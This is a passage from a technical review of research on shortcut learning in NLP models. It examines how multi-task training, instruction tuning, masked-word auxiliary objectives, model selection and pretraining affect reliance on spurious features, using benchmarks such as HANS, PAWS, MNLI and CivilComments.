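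Almost all of that gain came from the part of HANS in which the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise. BERT base's accuracy there rose from 75.8% to 89.5%, which is about what RoBERTa base scored without auxiliary data. On the other two parts, where the hypothesis is a grammatical unit or an unbroken stretch of the premise, BERT gained 2.8 and 0.4 points. RoBERTa's extra pretraining had improved accuracy on each of the three parts by more than ten points.

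This pattern fits the auxiliary data. Paraphrase pairs such as "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" and "Shanghai vs Bangkok?" differ only in word order, while few paraphrase pairs resemble "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept". The auxiliary data may also explain why RoBERTa base didn't benefit, since it was already close to its limit on rearranged words, the part of HANS where those data were useful. Tu and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa already generalises well enough from the minority examples in MNLI, but it was far less accurate on the other two parts of HANS and had plenty of room to improve there.

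### Whether the shortcut was really unknown

Neither model trained on the challenge set it was tested on. But the MNLI model trained on PAWS and the QQP model trained on HANS, and researchers had built both datasets to make the overlap rule fail. One could therefore object that the auxiliary data indirectly brought in knowledge of the shortcut.

Tu and colleagues addressed this by leaving out one auxiliary dataset at a time and retraining BERT base.

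| Target dataset | Left out | Robust accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, tested on HANS | Nothing | 68.2 (1.8) | |
| | PAWS | 64.6 (3.5) | −3.6 |
| | QQP | 63.2 (3.7) | −5.0 |
| | SNLI | 66.9 (1.5) | −1.3 |
| QQP, tested on PAWS | Nothing | 45.9 (2.1) | |
| | HANS | 45.3 (1.8) | −0.6 |
| | MNLI | 42.3 (1.8) | −3.6 |
| | SNLI | 44.2 (1.3) | −1.7 |

They conclude that the challenge sets are not much more helpful than ordinary benchmark data. This is convincing for the paraphrase task. Each target has only one challenge set among its auxiliary data, so leaving out HANS leaves the QQP model with no data designed to defeat the overlap rule. It still scored 45.3%, compared with 36.1% for the single-task model, so ordinary inference data produced nearly the whole gain.

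The objection is stronger for inference. Without PAWS, the MNLI model scored 64.6%, only 2.1 points above single-task BERT, a difference that could easily be due to chance given standard deviations of about 3.5. Each PAWS pair also contributed, on average, about four times as much as each QQP pair, since PAWS's 60,000 pairs accounted for 3.6 points and QQP's 364,000 for 5.0. But adding PAWS helped little without QQP. The model trained on MNLI, SNLI and PAWS scored 63.2%, barely better than one trained on MNLI alone.

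SNLI is the largest auxiliary dataset, but removing it hurt performance less than removing the main dataset from the other task. SNLI was collected in much the same way as MNLI, so it presumably has many of the same shortcuts. This result fits Tu and colleagues' view that diversity matters more than quantity, although the differences are small.

HANS may have helped so little because models can easily fit its templates with a narrow rule. McCoy and colleagues found a case of this when they added HANS-like examples to MNLI but withheld certain types. BERT then scored 0% on the withheld entailments with passive premises. The added data still included passive premises that did not entail the hypothesis, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means "not entailed".

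### The role of the target task's own minority examples

Auxiliary data could help by supplying counterexamples to the overlap rule or by helping the model learn from counterexamples already in the target dataset. To separate these effects, Tu and colleagues removed the full-overlap counterexamples from one dataset at a time and retrained the multi-task model for paraphrases. As a control, they removed the same number of random examples.

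| Removed from | Number of pairs | PAWS after removing minority examples | PAWS after removing random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (target) | 228 | 38.2 (0.7) | 44.3 (0.3) |
| MNLI (auxiliary) | 727 | 44.3 (2.0) | 45.0 (1.5) |

The 228 QQP pairs are about 0.06% of that dataset. Removing them cut accuracy to 38.2%, 6.1 points below the control, and eliminated most of the benefit of multi-task training. Removing MNLI's counterexamples made no clear difference. Tu and colleagues conclude that auxiliary data work mainly by helping the model generalise from minority examples in the target dataset. They explain the effect of pretraining the same way.

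The control also shows how noisy these experiments are. Removing 228 random pairs out of 364,000 should have no effect, yet accuracy was 1.6 points lower than with the full data. Differences of one or two points, including those from leaving out HANS or SNLI, therefore mean little.

The evidence about the target dataset is stronger than the evidence about the auxiliary data. When Tu and colleagues removed the 727 counterexamples from MNLI, the auxiliary data still included HANS, which has 15,000 non-entailment examples where every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise. In the earlier experiment, they left out HANS but kept the 727. The model had some auxiliary counterexamples in both experiments, so neither shows that it doesn't need them.

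It's also unclear how much of the gain depends on the 228 pairs. Tu and colleagues compare the multi-task model's 38.2% without those pairs with single-task BERT's 36.1%, and call the multi-task model only marginally better. But the single-task model had trained on the pairs, and they don't report one trained without them. Such a model might have scored lower, perhaps matching the overlap rule's 31%, in which case multi-task training would still have added about seven points.

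Even so, the 6.1-point drop is hard to explain unless the model was learning something from those few pairs that it could not learn from the auxiliary data. One plausible mechanism is that inference data make the encoder represent word order and grammatical roles more clearly. QQP's output layer still has to learn that these matter for paraphrases, which it can do only from QQP's own labels. In the terms of the feature-preference experiments, the auxiliary data would make the core feature more extractable, and the minority examples would then train the model to use it. Nobody seems to have measured extractability in these models before and after multi-task training.

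### Borrowing another task's features

Sharing an encoder can also do harm, because a feature that is essential for one task may be spurious for another. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, give the example of a model that learns both to recognise cows and to classify scenes. The scene task requires the encoder to represent the background. If most cows in the training photographs stand in pastures, the cow classifier can use the pasture to identify them, and it will then fail to recognise a cow in a river.

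They analyse two tasks, a and b, whose labels are each +1 or −1. Task a depends only on feature F_a and task b only on F_b. The two labels agree with probability m in the training data, but m may change later. They prove that the best classifier for task a on the training data gives some weight to F_b unless m is one half. Even when m is one half, a model trained on limited data will give F_b some weight because of noise.

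A simple version shows why. Suppose both labels are equally common, and each feature is normally distributed around +μ or −μ, depending on its own task's label, with variance σ². The log-odds that task a's label is +1 are then

2μF_a/σ² + log[(m·e^L + 1 − m) / ((1 − m)·e^L + m)], where L = 2μF_b/σ²

The second term is the contribution of the other task's feature. It is zero when m is one half. When the labels agree 90% of the time, it can multiply or divide the odds by as much as nine. If the relationship between the labels reverses after deployment, the same term shifts the prediction in the wrong direction.

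The formula gives the best prediction from the two features, regardless of how many tasks the model has trained on. Using F_b helps a single-task model just as much, because F_b also predicts label a in its training data. So the theorem alone doesn't show that multi-task training increases reliance on F_b. But multi-task training adds a second set of labels that trains the encoder to represent F_b well, which makes F_b easy for the first task's output layer to use.

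Hu and colleagues tested this on two artificial datasets. One has numerical variables with a known causal structure. The other, Multi-MNIST, has images of two handwritten digits side by side, and the tasks are to identify the left digit and the right digit. They measured how strongly each prediction responds to small changes in each feature, then calculated the share of the total response that came from features irrelevant to the task.

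| Dataset | Training | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Share from irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical variables | Single-task | 93.1 | 90.6 | 12.8% |
| | Multi-task | 93.6 | 88.2 | 24.6% |
| Multi-MNIST | Single-task | 98.1 | 87.4 | 26.1% |
| | Multi-task | 98.7 | 84.6 | 32.8% |

Multi-task training increased the use of irrelevant features on both datasets and lowered validation accuracy by two to three points. The multi-task models fitted the training data slightly better, so interference between tasks during training doesn't explain the worse results. The single-task models also used irrelevant features, as the formula predicts.

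Their remedy splits the encoder into several modules and learns how much each task should use each module. Training penalises correlations between the modules' outputs. It also penalises a task's use of a module if changing the amount of use would affect the error differently in the training and validation data. The method doesn't require anyone to identify the spurious features, but it does need labelled validation data in which the tasks are related differently than in the training data.

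Multi-task training gave mixed results on more realistic datasets. Hu and colleagues used five benchmarks whose training and test data differed. Single-task training did better than ordinary multi-task training by 3.3% on Multi-MNIST and 0.2% on MovieLens, a set of film ratings, but worse by 2.4%, 2.5% and 12.2% on the three sets of real images. So multi-task training can help overall even when it leads a model to use one task's spurious features in another. The modular method did better than ordinary multi-task training on all five benchmarks, by 5.5% on average, which suggests that some of this reliance on other tasks' spurious features was avoidable.

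The only evidence from text comes from MovieLens, and it is slight. Each task covers one film genre, and the inputs include the words in the film's title. For children's films, the ordinary multi-task model used one module that improved performance on the training data but worsened it on the validation data. The most influential words for that module included "strip" and "die". Hu and colleagues think these words became linked to children's films through the word "club", which occurs in some children's titles and often appears alongside "strip" and "die" in the titles of crime and war films. With their method, the most influential words for children's films included "Jungle" and "Alice".

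Chai, Lu and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlation in Multi-Task Learning*, look for the harmful pairs of tasks directly. They resample each task's data to change its class proportions, and measure how much the correlation between its labels and another task's labels shifts. They use this shift to identify "spurious tasks", then fine-tune each task's output layer to ignore information about them. The method improved generalisation on six benchmarks, all of them image datasets.

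These findings don't transfer straightforwardly to Tu and colleagues' experiments. In the image datasets, every picture has a label for every task, and the harm comes from correlations between those labels. A sentence pair in MNLI has an inference label but no paraphrase label, so there is no such correlation to learn. A more likely danger for language models is that the tasks share a shortcut. In both MNLI and QQP, a model can improve its accuracy by treating high word overlap as a sign of entailment or paraphrase, so training on both could have strengthened that rule. It evidently didn't on HANS and PAWS, but Tu and colleagues tested only one pair of tasks, and training could have strengthened other shortcuts that no challenge set tests for.

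### Training on hundreds of tasks

Later work greatly increased the number of tasks. Pre-finetuning adds a stage of training on many labelled datasets between pretraining and the final fine-tuning. Instruction tuning rewrites such datasets as instructions with answers, so one model can handle all of them without separate output layers. FLAN is a well-known collection of this kind. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zeroshot Task Generalization*, which introduced the T0 model, converted a large set of supervised datasets into prompts with varied wording. Both projects mainly measured accuracy on tasks left out of training, which doesn't show whether a model reaches its answers through a shortcut.

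A direct test would be to train copies of one pretrained model with and without the task mixture, then compare their robust accuracy at similar in-distribution accuracy. The mixture would have to exclude the challenge data and anything close to them. No published study appears to have done this for a mixture of hundreds of labelled tasks.

*Mind the instructions* (Weber, Bruni and Hupkes, 2023) comes closest to testing this. It compares LLaMA, pretrained models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to Alpaca, the same models after instruction tuning, giving both a few labelled examples in the prompt. It also compares them to RoBERTa models fine-tuned on each task. The tests pair MNLI with HANS and ANLI, QQP with PAWS, and a question-answering dataset with harder versions of it.

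They plotted each model's score on the challenge data against its score on the ordinary data, after adjusting both for chance, and fitted a line through the origin. A slope of 1 means a model does equally well on both. The prompted models had slopes significantly closer to 1 than the fine-tuned ones, and Alpaca did slightly better than LLaMA. But the prompted models were weaker overall, and part of the remaining gap may exist only because the challenge data are harder.

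Weber and colleagues removed that problem by testing the models on challenge data only and varying whether the examples in the prompt came from the ordinary dataset or the challenge set. The source of the examples made little difference to the prompted models but a large difference to fine-tuned RoBERTa. This result shows that a large model seldom learns a new shortcut from a few examples, but it can't show whether the model already had one, because a model that always follows word overlap would also be unaffected by the choice of examples.

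Alpaca's small advantage is therefore the main evidence that instruction tuning itself reduces reliance on spurious features. It is only indirect evidence about multi-task training, because Alpaca's training data are instructions and answers generated by a language model, not a mixture of labelled datasets. The comparison between davinci and text-davinci-002 described earlier shows a larger effect in the same direction, but those two models also differ in their pretraining data.

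Weber and colleagues also found, across 1,536 set-ups, that instruction tuning made models more consistent when irrelevant aspects of the prompt varied. This robustness is useful, but a consistent model can still rely on a shortcut. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) shows that instruction data can also introduce shortcuts, such as relying on sentence structures associated with a particular topic.

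Instruction-tuned models can still follow the overlap rule. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested several chat models on HANS, with either no examples in the prompt or three random ones from MNLI. The table gives the share of non-entailments each model got right, first with no examples and then with three.

| Model | Rearranged words | Unbroken stretch | Grammatical unit |
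|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 42.2 / 48.5 | 6.0 / 12.4 | 0.8 / 12.1 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 40.7 / 3.6 | 53.8 / 3.1 | 34.9 / 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 83.8 / 38.7 | 58.3 / 23.3 | 40.2 / 9.3 |
| GPT-4 | 100.0 / 99.3 | 73.5 / 71.3 | 80.0 / 92.0 |

With no examples in the prompt, LLaMA2-Chat-13B got 99.7% of the entailments right when the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise, but only 6.0% of the non-entailments. Three ordinary examples made LLaMA2-Chat-70B answer "entailment" almost every time on HANS, although its accuracy on MNLI stayed at about 58%. This seems to conflict with Weber and colleagues' finding that the examples in the prompt matter little. The results may differ because Weber and colleagues balanced the labels of their examples, whereas Yuan and colleagues chose examples at random.

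Prompting for step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias but didn't always improve accuracy. With no examples in the prompt, it raised LLaMA2-Chat-13B's accuracy on the unbroken-stretch non-entailments from 6.0% to 56.8%, but lowered it on the matching entailments from 99.7% to 52.5%. The model no longer favoured "entailment", but it did little better than random guessing on either set.

GPT-4 handled most of HANS well but was vulnerable to another shortcut. When Yuan and colleagues added a harmless phrase such as "and green is not red" to the end of each MNLI hypothesis, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. Some of the drop is probably due to the odd text, because phrases without negation, repeated five times, also lowered accuracy, to 67.4%. These models are now old, and without the untuned versions for comparison, we can't tell whether instruction tuning increased or reduced their reliance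 on shortcuts.

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compares eight pairs of tuned and untuned models, with between 0.6 billion and a trillion parameters, but doesn't test a specific spurious feature. On MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations, the untuned model did better in six of the eight pairs when the prompt contained no worked examples. In the largest pair, Kimi-K2, the untuned model scored 76.2% and the tuned model scored 70.1%.

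Munjal and colleagues take this as a sign that the gains from instruction tuning don't transfer reliably to new domains, but the comparison has a serious confound. They counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. The untuned models started their attempts from different likely first words, while the tuned models used ordinary random sampling, which may produce less variety. In the MedCalc results, two untuned models, SmolLM-3B and Llama-3B, also have identical scores in six of seven categories, which looks like a copying error. These two models account for the largest differences in favour of the untuned models.

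Munjal and colleagues also report that tuned models did much worse on mathematics problems altered so that familiar solution patterns no longer work. Kimi-K2 fell from 94.2% to 76.3%, and Llama3-70B from 59.8% to 22.2%. The altered problems may simply be harder, so the drop doesn't by itself show that the models relied on a shortcut. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't isolate which part of instruction tuning causes the differences. Shuieh and colleagues controlled the spurious feature in their post-training experiments, but they started from models that were already instruction-tuned, so their results can't show what the earlier tuning contributed.

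## Adding the pretraining objective as a second task

Labelled data from a related task aren't always available, and choosing them takes some idea of what the model is missing. Kulkarni and colleagues tried a second task that needs no new data. While BERT learns to classify comments as toxic or not, it also fills in masked words in those same comments, as it did during pretraining. Training minimises

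L = L_target + α · L_masked + β · (size of the shared representation)

L_target is the ordinary classification loss and L_masked is the loss on the masked words. The last term sums the absolute values of the activations that BERT passes to the two output layers, which penalises the model for using many activations or large ones. The values tried for both α and β were 0.37, 1 and 2.72.

The idea has two forerunners. In *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020), Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model filled in missing words in the task's own text. This improved accuracy on that task but made the model worse at transferring to others. *Should We Be Pre-training?* (2021) then argued for training that takes the target task into account from the start. Both papers focused on average performance, while Kulkarni and colleagues studied performance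 on the group of examples where the model does worst.

### Why reconstruction can favour core features

Their argument starts from a toy problem. Each example has a label y and a spurious attribute s, both either +1 or −1, and s equals y in 900 of the 1,000 training examples. The model's input is two numbers: a core feature, normally distributed around y with variance 0.6, and a spurious feature, normally distributed around s with variance 0.1. The core feature is therefore a noisy measure of y, while the spurious feature is a more precise measure of s. Either feature alone gives the right answer in about 90% of the training examples, so both are useful to a classifier. On minority examples, where s differs from y, the two features point in opposite directions.

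The second task is to recover each feature x from a noisy copy, x̃ = x + ε, using a single weight w. The expected squared error of w·x̃ is lowest at

w* = E[x·x̃] / E[x̃²] = (σ² + μ²) / (σ² + μ² + σ²_noise)

where σ² is the feature's variance and μ its mean for a given label or attribute. The second step holds because the noise averages zero and is independent of x. Here μ is ±1, so μ² is 1, and the noise has variance 1. The best weight is 1.6/2.6 ≈ 0.62 for the core feature and 1.1/2.1 ≈ 0.52 for the spurious one. A feature that varies more stands out better against the noise, so the best reconstruction keeps more of it. Without noise both weights would be 1, and as the noise grows their ratio approaches 1.45.

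This formula doesn't include the label. Reconstruction favours whichever feature varies more, so it helps here only because the core feature varies more than the spurious one. Earlier work gives a reason to study this case, since it showed that linear classifiers rely on the spurious feature when the core feature varies more. But it's unclear whether core features vary more in real text. The topic and style of online comments, for example, vary enormously but are weak evidence of whether a comment is toxic. Hiding whole words is also quite different from adding a little noise to every feature. Chiang's argument about masked words doesn't depend on variances, and may be the better reason to expect some benefit.

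### Why the shared layer needs a constraint

In the toy model, a shared layer multiplies the core and spurious features by weights a_core and a_spur, and each task has its own output layer. A preference of 0.62 to 0.52 for the core feature achieves little if the classifier's output layer can undo it by scaling the spurious feature back up. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore fix the total |a_core| + |a_spur| and limit the weights of the reconstruction layer.

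When the total weight is only 0.1, the model can't reconstruct either feature properly. A small amount of weight then reduces the reconstruction error in proportion to σ² + μ², which is 1.6 for the core feature and 1.1 for the spurious one. The error is therefore lowest when all the weight goes to the core feature, which leaves the classifier little else to use. When the total is 10, the model has enough weight for both features.

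| Training | Worst-group accuracy, total of 0.1 | Worst-group accuracy, total of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Target task only | 64.2 | 48.3 |
| Target task and reconstruction | 94.0 | 0.0 |

With the loose constraint, adding reconstruction was much worse than leaving it out. A score of 0.0 means the classifier followed the spurious feature on every example of some minority group. The lack of competition explains why reconstruction didn't help, but it doesn't explain why reconstruction made results worse.

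The 94.0% accuracy is also higher than the stated variances allow. The test set is balanced, so s carries no information about y, and no classifier can have an expected accuracy above about 90%. If 0.6 and 0.1 were standard deviations instead, the limit would be about 95%, and the best reconstruction weights would be 0.58 and 0.50, which favor the same feature but by less.

### Results on text

The method used on BERT penalises activations because nobody can identify which of BERT's weights are the "core weights". This may be a weaker constraint than the one in the toy model. Training could shrink BERT's activations and enlarge the weights of the output layers, which would lower the penalty without changing any prediction, and only mild weight decay discourages this.

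The main results are worst-group accuracies, with standard deviations over five runs in brackets. Just Train Twice trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong.

| Method | Group labels | CivilComments | MNLI (negation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Validation only | 61.3 (2.0) | 67.6 (1.2) |
| Just Train Twice | Validation only | 67.8 (1.6) | 67.5 (1.9) |
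| Word-filling and constraint | Validation only | 68.2 (3.2) | 69.7 (1.5) |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 69.9 (1.2) | 78.0 (0.7) |

The method closes most of the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and group DRO on CivilComments, and about a fifth of it on MNLI. For comparison, Izmailov and colleagues gained 14 points on the same MNLI measure by replacing BERT base with DeBERTa base.

The rows come from different set-ups. Kulkarni and colleagues copied the text results for the other three methods from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021). Idrissi and colleagues used their own code and trained for 7 epochs, while the new method had up to 50, with early stopping. Tu and colleagues found that longer training by itself helps with minority examples, so the extra epochs could account for some of the two-point gain on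 MNLI. On CivilComments, Idrissi and colleagues came within a point of the new method, reaching 67.5% just by sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally often.

A second set of experiments avoids this problem because Kulkarni and colleagues ran every version themselves. They tested the two parts of the method separately. To save computing time, they used 5% of CivilComments, with 13,770 training comments.

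| Training | Model chosen without group labels | Model chosen with group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 51.6 (5.6) | 67.4 (2.1) |
| Constraint only | 51.6 (4.0) | 66.3 (1.6) |
| Word-filling only | 58.3 (6.6) | 68.5 (0.4) |
| Both | 53.7 (4.3) | 69.4 (1.7) |

They conclude that both parts are necessary, because only the combination beat ordinary fine-tuning on both this dataset and Waterbirds, with and without group labels. But the relevant results for unknown features are in the first column, where word-filling did best on its own and adding the constraint lowered the score by 4.6 points.

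The results vary too much between runs to support firm conclusions. With five runs each, the 6.7-point gain from word-filling has a standard error of about 3.9 points, and the 4.6-point loss from the constraint has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The worst group is probably tiny as well. In the full training set, 6.6% of comments are toxic and mention an identity. At that rate, the small test set would have about 320 such comments, spread over eight identities.

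So the table doesn't show that the constraint is harmful, but it doesn't support the claim that text models need it. The sensitivity analysis doesn't support that claim either. On the small CivilComments set, a stronger constraint tended to go with lower worst-group accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.30), while on Waterbirds it tended to go with higher accuracy (0.41). The toy model's prediction seems to hold for the images but not for the text.

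Without group labels, average accuracy on the small set was 83.9% for ordinary fine-tuning, 83.9% with word-filling, and 84.4% with both word-filling and the constraint. With group labels it was 81.4%, 80.3% and 82.0%, so word-filling alone lowered it by about a point. The kind of second task also mattered. When they kept the constraint but replaced word-filling with next-word prediction, worst-group accuracy without group labels was 50.9%, no better than ordinary fine-tuning. They suggest that next-word prediction doesn't suit BERT, which learned in pretraining to use the words on both sides of a gap.

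### Starting without pretraining

Kulkarni and colleagues repeated the small CivilComments experiment with a BERT that started from random weights.

| Starting point | Training | Without group labels | With group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Ordinary | 31.1 (7.2) | 54.0 (3.7) |
| | Just Train Twice | 34.9 (8.9) | 58.7 (1.3) |
| | Word-filling and constraint | 31.3 (7.6) | 56.2 (0.9) |
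| Pretrained | Ordinary | 51.6 (5.6) | 67.4 (2.1) |
| | Just Train Twice | 52.5 (5.2) | 68.0 (1.8) |
| | Word-filling and constraint | 53.7 (4.3) | 69.4 (1.7) |

Adding the second task helps only when group labels are available. It then improves on ordinary training by about two points, whether or not the model was pretrained, though Just Train Twice does better without pretraining. On Waterbirds, the method failed without pretraining, scoring 12.0% with group labels, compared with 49.9% for Just Train Twice.

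Their explanation is that a model can hardly learn to fill in words from such a small dataset alone, and that a second task the model does badly can't influence how it learns the first. That is plausible, but in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* (2022), models pretrained only on a task's own text rivalled conventionally pretrained ones in ordinary performance across ten datasets. Chiang also reduced false alarms in hate speech detection by pretraining on the task's own text. In both cases, the models learned to fill in words first, as a separate stage, so the order may matter as much as the amount of text. The datasets also differ in size, though, and nobody seems to have compared the worst-group accuracy of models pretrained first with that of models trained on both tasks together.

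Ordinary pretraining had the largest effect in the table. It raised worst-group accuracy by 20.5 points without group labels and 13.4 with them, while average accuracy without group labels rose by only 3.2. The second task added about two points to the gain from pretraining.

### Choosing the final model

When Kulkarni and colleagues used group labels to choose the final model by worst-group accuracy instead of average accuracy, the full method and ordinary fine-tuning each gained almost 16 points on the small CivilComments set.

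All the results on MNLI and the full CivilComments set relied on group labels for this choice, so they show how well the method works when the spurious feature is known and labelled in the validation data. There is no MNLI result for an unknown feature.

Idrissi and colleagues found an equally large effect. When they chose models by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training and 19.7 for Just Train Twice, averaged over MNLI, CivilComments and two image datasets. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

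Average accuracy may be a needlessly bad criterion, though. When there are no group labels, *Change is Hard* (2023) uses the lowest per-class accuracy instead. This needs only the ordinary labels, and it suits CivilComments, where a model can misclassify many toxic comments and still have high average accuracy.

Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) chose models this way in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 63.2% on CivilComments with or without group labels, and on MNLI it scored 69.5% with them and 66.4% without. Their own method adjusts a fine-tuned model's outputs along the few directions where its errors concentrate. Without group labels, it scored 71.6% on CivilComments and 69.7% on MNLI. Kulkarni and colleagues needed group labels to reach the same MNLI score. Just Train Twice still scored only 51.0% on CivilComments,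 compared with a published 69.3% with group labels. The 16-point gap may therefore partly reflect a poor criterion for choosing models, at least for ordinary fine-tuning.

Choosing models based on some of the groups doesn't necessarily help with the rest. Gourabathina and colleagues also chose models using a single identity, such as Black or Muslim, and measured the worst group over all eight. Their method scored between 65% and 67%, lower than when they used no identity. A team that selects models using the spurious features it knows about could end up with one that does worse on a feature it has missed.

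*ShakyPrepend* (2026) reports that even with complete group labels, tuning for the worst group becomes unreliable when samples are small, and that tuning for overall loss is then often safer. On one dataset in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), validation scores were an unreliable predictor of test scores even with the true group labels. With automatically inferred group labels, choosing by validation score was about as good as choosing at random.

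### More text from the task, or from elsewhere

Training BERT to fill in words from more comments did not improve its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) continued BERT's pretraining on 1.55 million unlabelled comments from the same source as that dataset, then fine-tuned it as usual. Worst-group accuracy was 65.7%, compared with 66.6% without the extra stage. Even training on the extra comments with their true labels raised it only to 69.4%.

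They suggest that BERT's original pretraining text was already similar enough to online comments. They also note that continued pretraining had previously helped models move to a new kind of text, such as biomedical papers, whereas the problem here is accuracy on groups within familiar text. That matches Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule of thumb that pretraining helps mainly with inputs unlike the training data. Their baseline also balanced toxic and non-toxic comments, which may already provide much of the benefit that word-filling gives an unbalanced model.

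He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, tested nearly the same method as Kulkarni and colleagues for a different purpose. They fine-tuned RoBERTa base on SNLI while also training it to fill in missing words in SNLI's own sentences, with a penalty on the size of the representation. On MNLI, accuracy stayed at 79.9%, while calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 4.1 to 1.3 points. On paraphrases from Twitter, accuracy rose by half a point and calibration error fell from 10.1 to 6.5. The second task mostly made the model less overconfident without changing its answers. Lower confidence may make mistakes easier to catch, but it doesn't mean the model relies less on shortcuts.

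Kulkarni and colleagues left the use of outside text to future work. Several groups have since studied it as replay, which means mixing general pretraining text into fine-tuning. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) notes that this amounts to adding the pretraining loss as a penalty, so the objective is the same as in Kulkarni and colleagues' work and only the text differs. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay improves performance on the target task as well as reducing forgetting. It made training models with 150 million parameters up to 1.87 times as data-efficient on the target task. In models with 8 billion parameters, it raised success at web navigation by 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%.

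*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that, even for ordinary accuracy, replay can't replace seeing a field's text early in pretraining. More importantly for spurious features, these studies measured performance on the target task, which can improve while the model still relies on a shortcut. If replay helps a model learn more from scarce examples, it might also help it learn more from minority examples, and a test on HANS or PAWS would show whether it does.

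## Comparisons across many models and datasets

HANS and PAWS each test for a single shortcut that had to be known in advance. Researchers can avoid this by testing a model on text from a source it wasn't trained on. If a classifier has learned quirks of its training reviews, its accuracy should fall on reviews from elsewhere, whether or not anyone knows what the quirks are. But accuracy can also fall for other reasons, such as harder examples or unfamiliar vocabulary.

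### Text from a different source

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared pretrained models with older ones on seven datasets. They split some datasets by origin, such as restaurant reviews by cuisine and MNLI sentence pairs by genre. They also paired two similar datasets, the short expert film reviews in SST-2 and the long amateur ones in IMDb. They trained each model on one part or dataset and tested it on another. The older models lacked BERT's kind of pretraining, but most used word2vec or GloVe word vectors, which are learned from large text collections.

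The table gives scores on the training source and then on the new one. The film-review rows show accuracy, and the similarity rows show the correlation (times 100) between the model's and people's ratings of how alike two sentences are. LSTMs and convolutional networks are older designs, and here they use word2vec.

| Training source, new source | LSTM | Convolutional | BERT base | BERT large | RoBERTa large |
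|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity: image captions, video captions | 75.7, 38.3 | 81.8, 62.0 | 91.8, 89.5 | 92.8, 90.5 | 94.2, 94.3 |
| Similarity: headlines, news paraphrases | 66.2, −1.9 | 67.4, 9.8 | 87.0, 69.9 | 88.3, 63.6 | 91.3, 75.5 |
| Film reviews: SST-2, IMDb | 87.5, 78.0 | 85.3, 81.0 | 91.9, 87.5 | 93.6, 88.3 | 95.6, 92.8 |
| Film reviews: IMDb, SST-2 | 89.9, 63.7 | 91.0, 83.0 | 91.8, 87.6 | 92.9, 88.6 | 94.3, 91.0 |

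The pretrained models usually lost less performance when the data changed, most clearly on sentence similarity. But BERT base and the convolutional network both lost just over 4 points when moved from SST-2 to IMDb, and most of the older networks were about as stable as the pretrained ones on the restaurant reviews. Differences in difficulty between datasets also make the drops harder to interpret. On questions about news articles, BERT base lost 6.6 points when moved from CNN to the Daily Mail but gained 3.6 in the opposite direction, so the Daily Mail questions are probably harder.

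Accuracy on MNLI changed little across genres. BERT base trained on telephone conversations scored 81.4% on that genre, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. However, crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for every genre under the same instructions, so the overlap and negation shortcuts probably work about equally well in all of them. BERT base trained on all of MNLI still did badly on HANS. A small drop in accuracy on a new source is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't rely on a shortcut, because the spurious feature may still predict the label there.

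Larger versions of BERT and ALBERT did not lose less than smaller ones. BERT large lost 24.7 points between headlines and news paraphrases, compared with 17.1 for BERT base. RoBERTa was generally more robust than BERT large, and Hendrycks and colleagues think its larger and more diverse pretraining text is one reason. That is plausible, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of its variety. They argue that amount can't be the whole explanation, because GloVe did poorly despite being trained on about 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with only about 3 billion for BERT. But GloVe supplies only one vector per word, and the network that combines the words starts from random weights, so GloVe's results are weak evidence of what more text would do for a model like BERT.

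### Wrong labels

Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, reached the opposite conclusion on a different problem. They trained the same kinds of models on SST-2 and IMDb with 30% to 90% of the training labels randomly flipped and the test labels unchanged. The accuracy of the pretrained models changed more as the share of flipped labels rose.

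The results for 30% are the most informative, because at 50% the labels carry no information and above 50% most of them are wrong. The paper's appendix gives two sets of accuracies, with no explanation for the difference. In one set, RoBERTa fell from 94.9% to 88.7% and the better LSTM from 86.3% to 82.9%, so RoBERTa lost more accuracy but still scored higher. In the other set, which the main comparison uses, RoBERTa fell to 69.8% and the LSTM again scored 82.9%.

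Their robustness score is also odd. It divides the change in the share of flipped labels by the change in accuracy, so a model whose accuracy barely changes gets a very high score no matter how inaccurate it is. A simple model that combines word2vec vectors scored highest, with an accuracy of about 81% both with clean labels and with 30% of them flipped.

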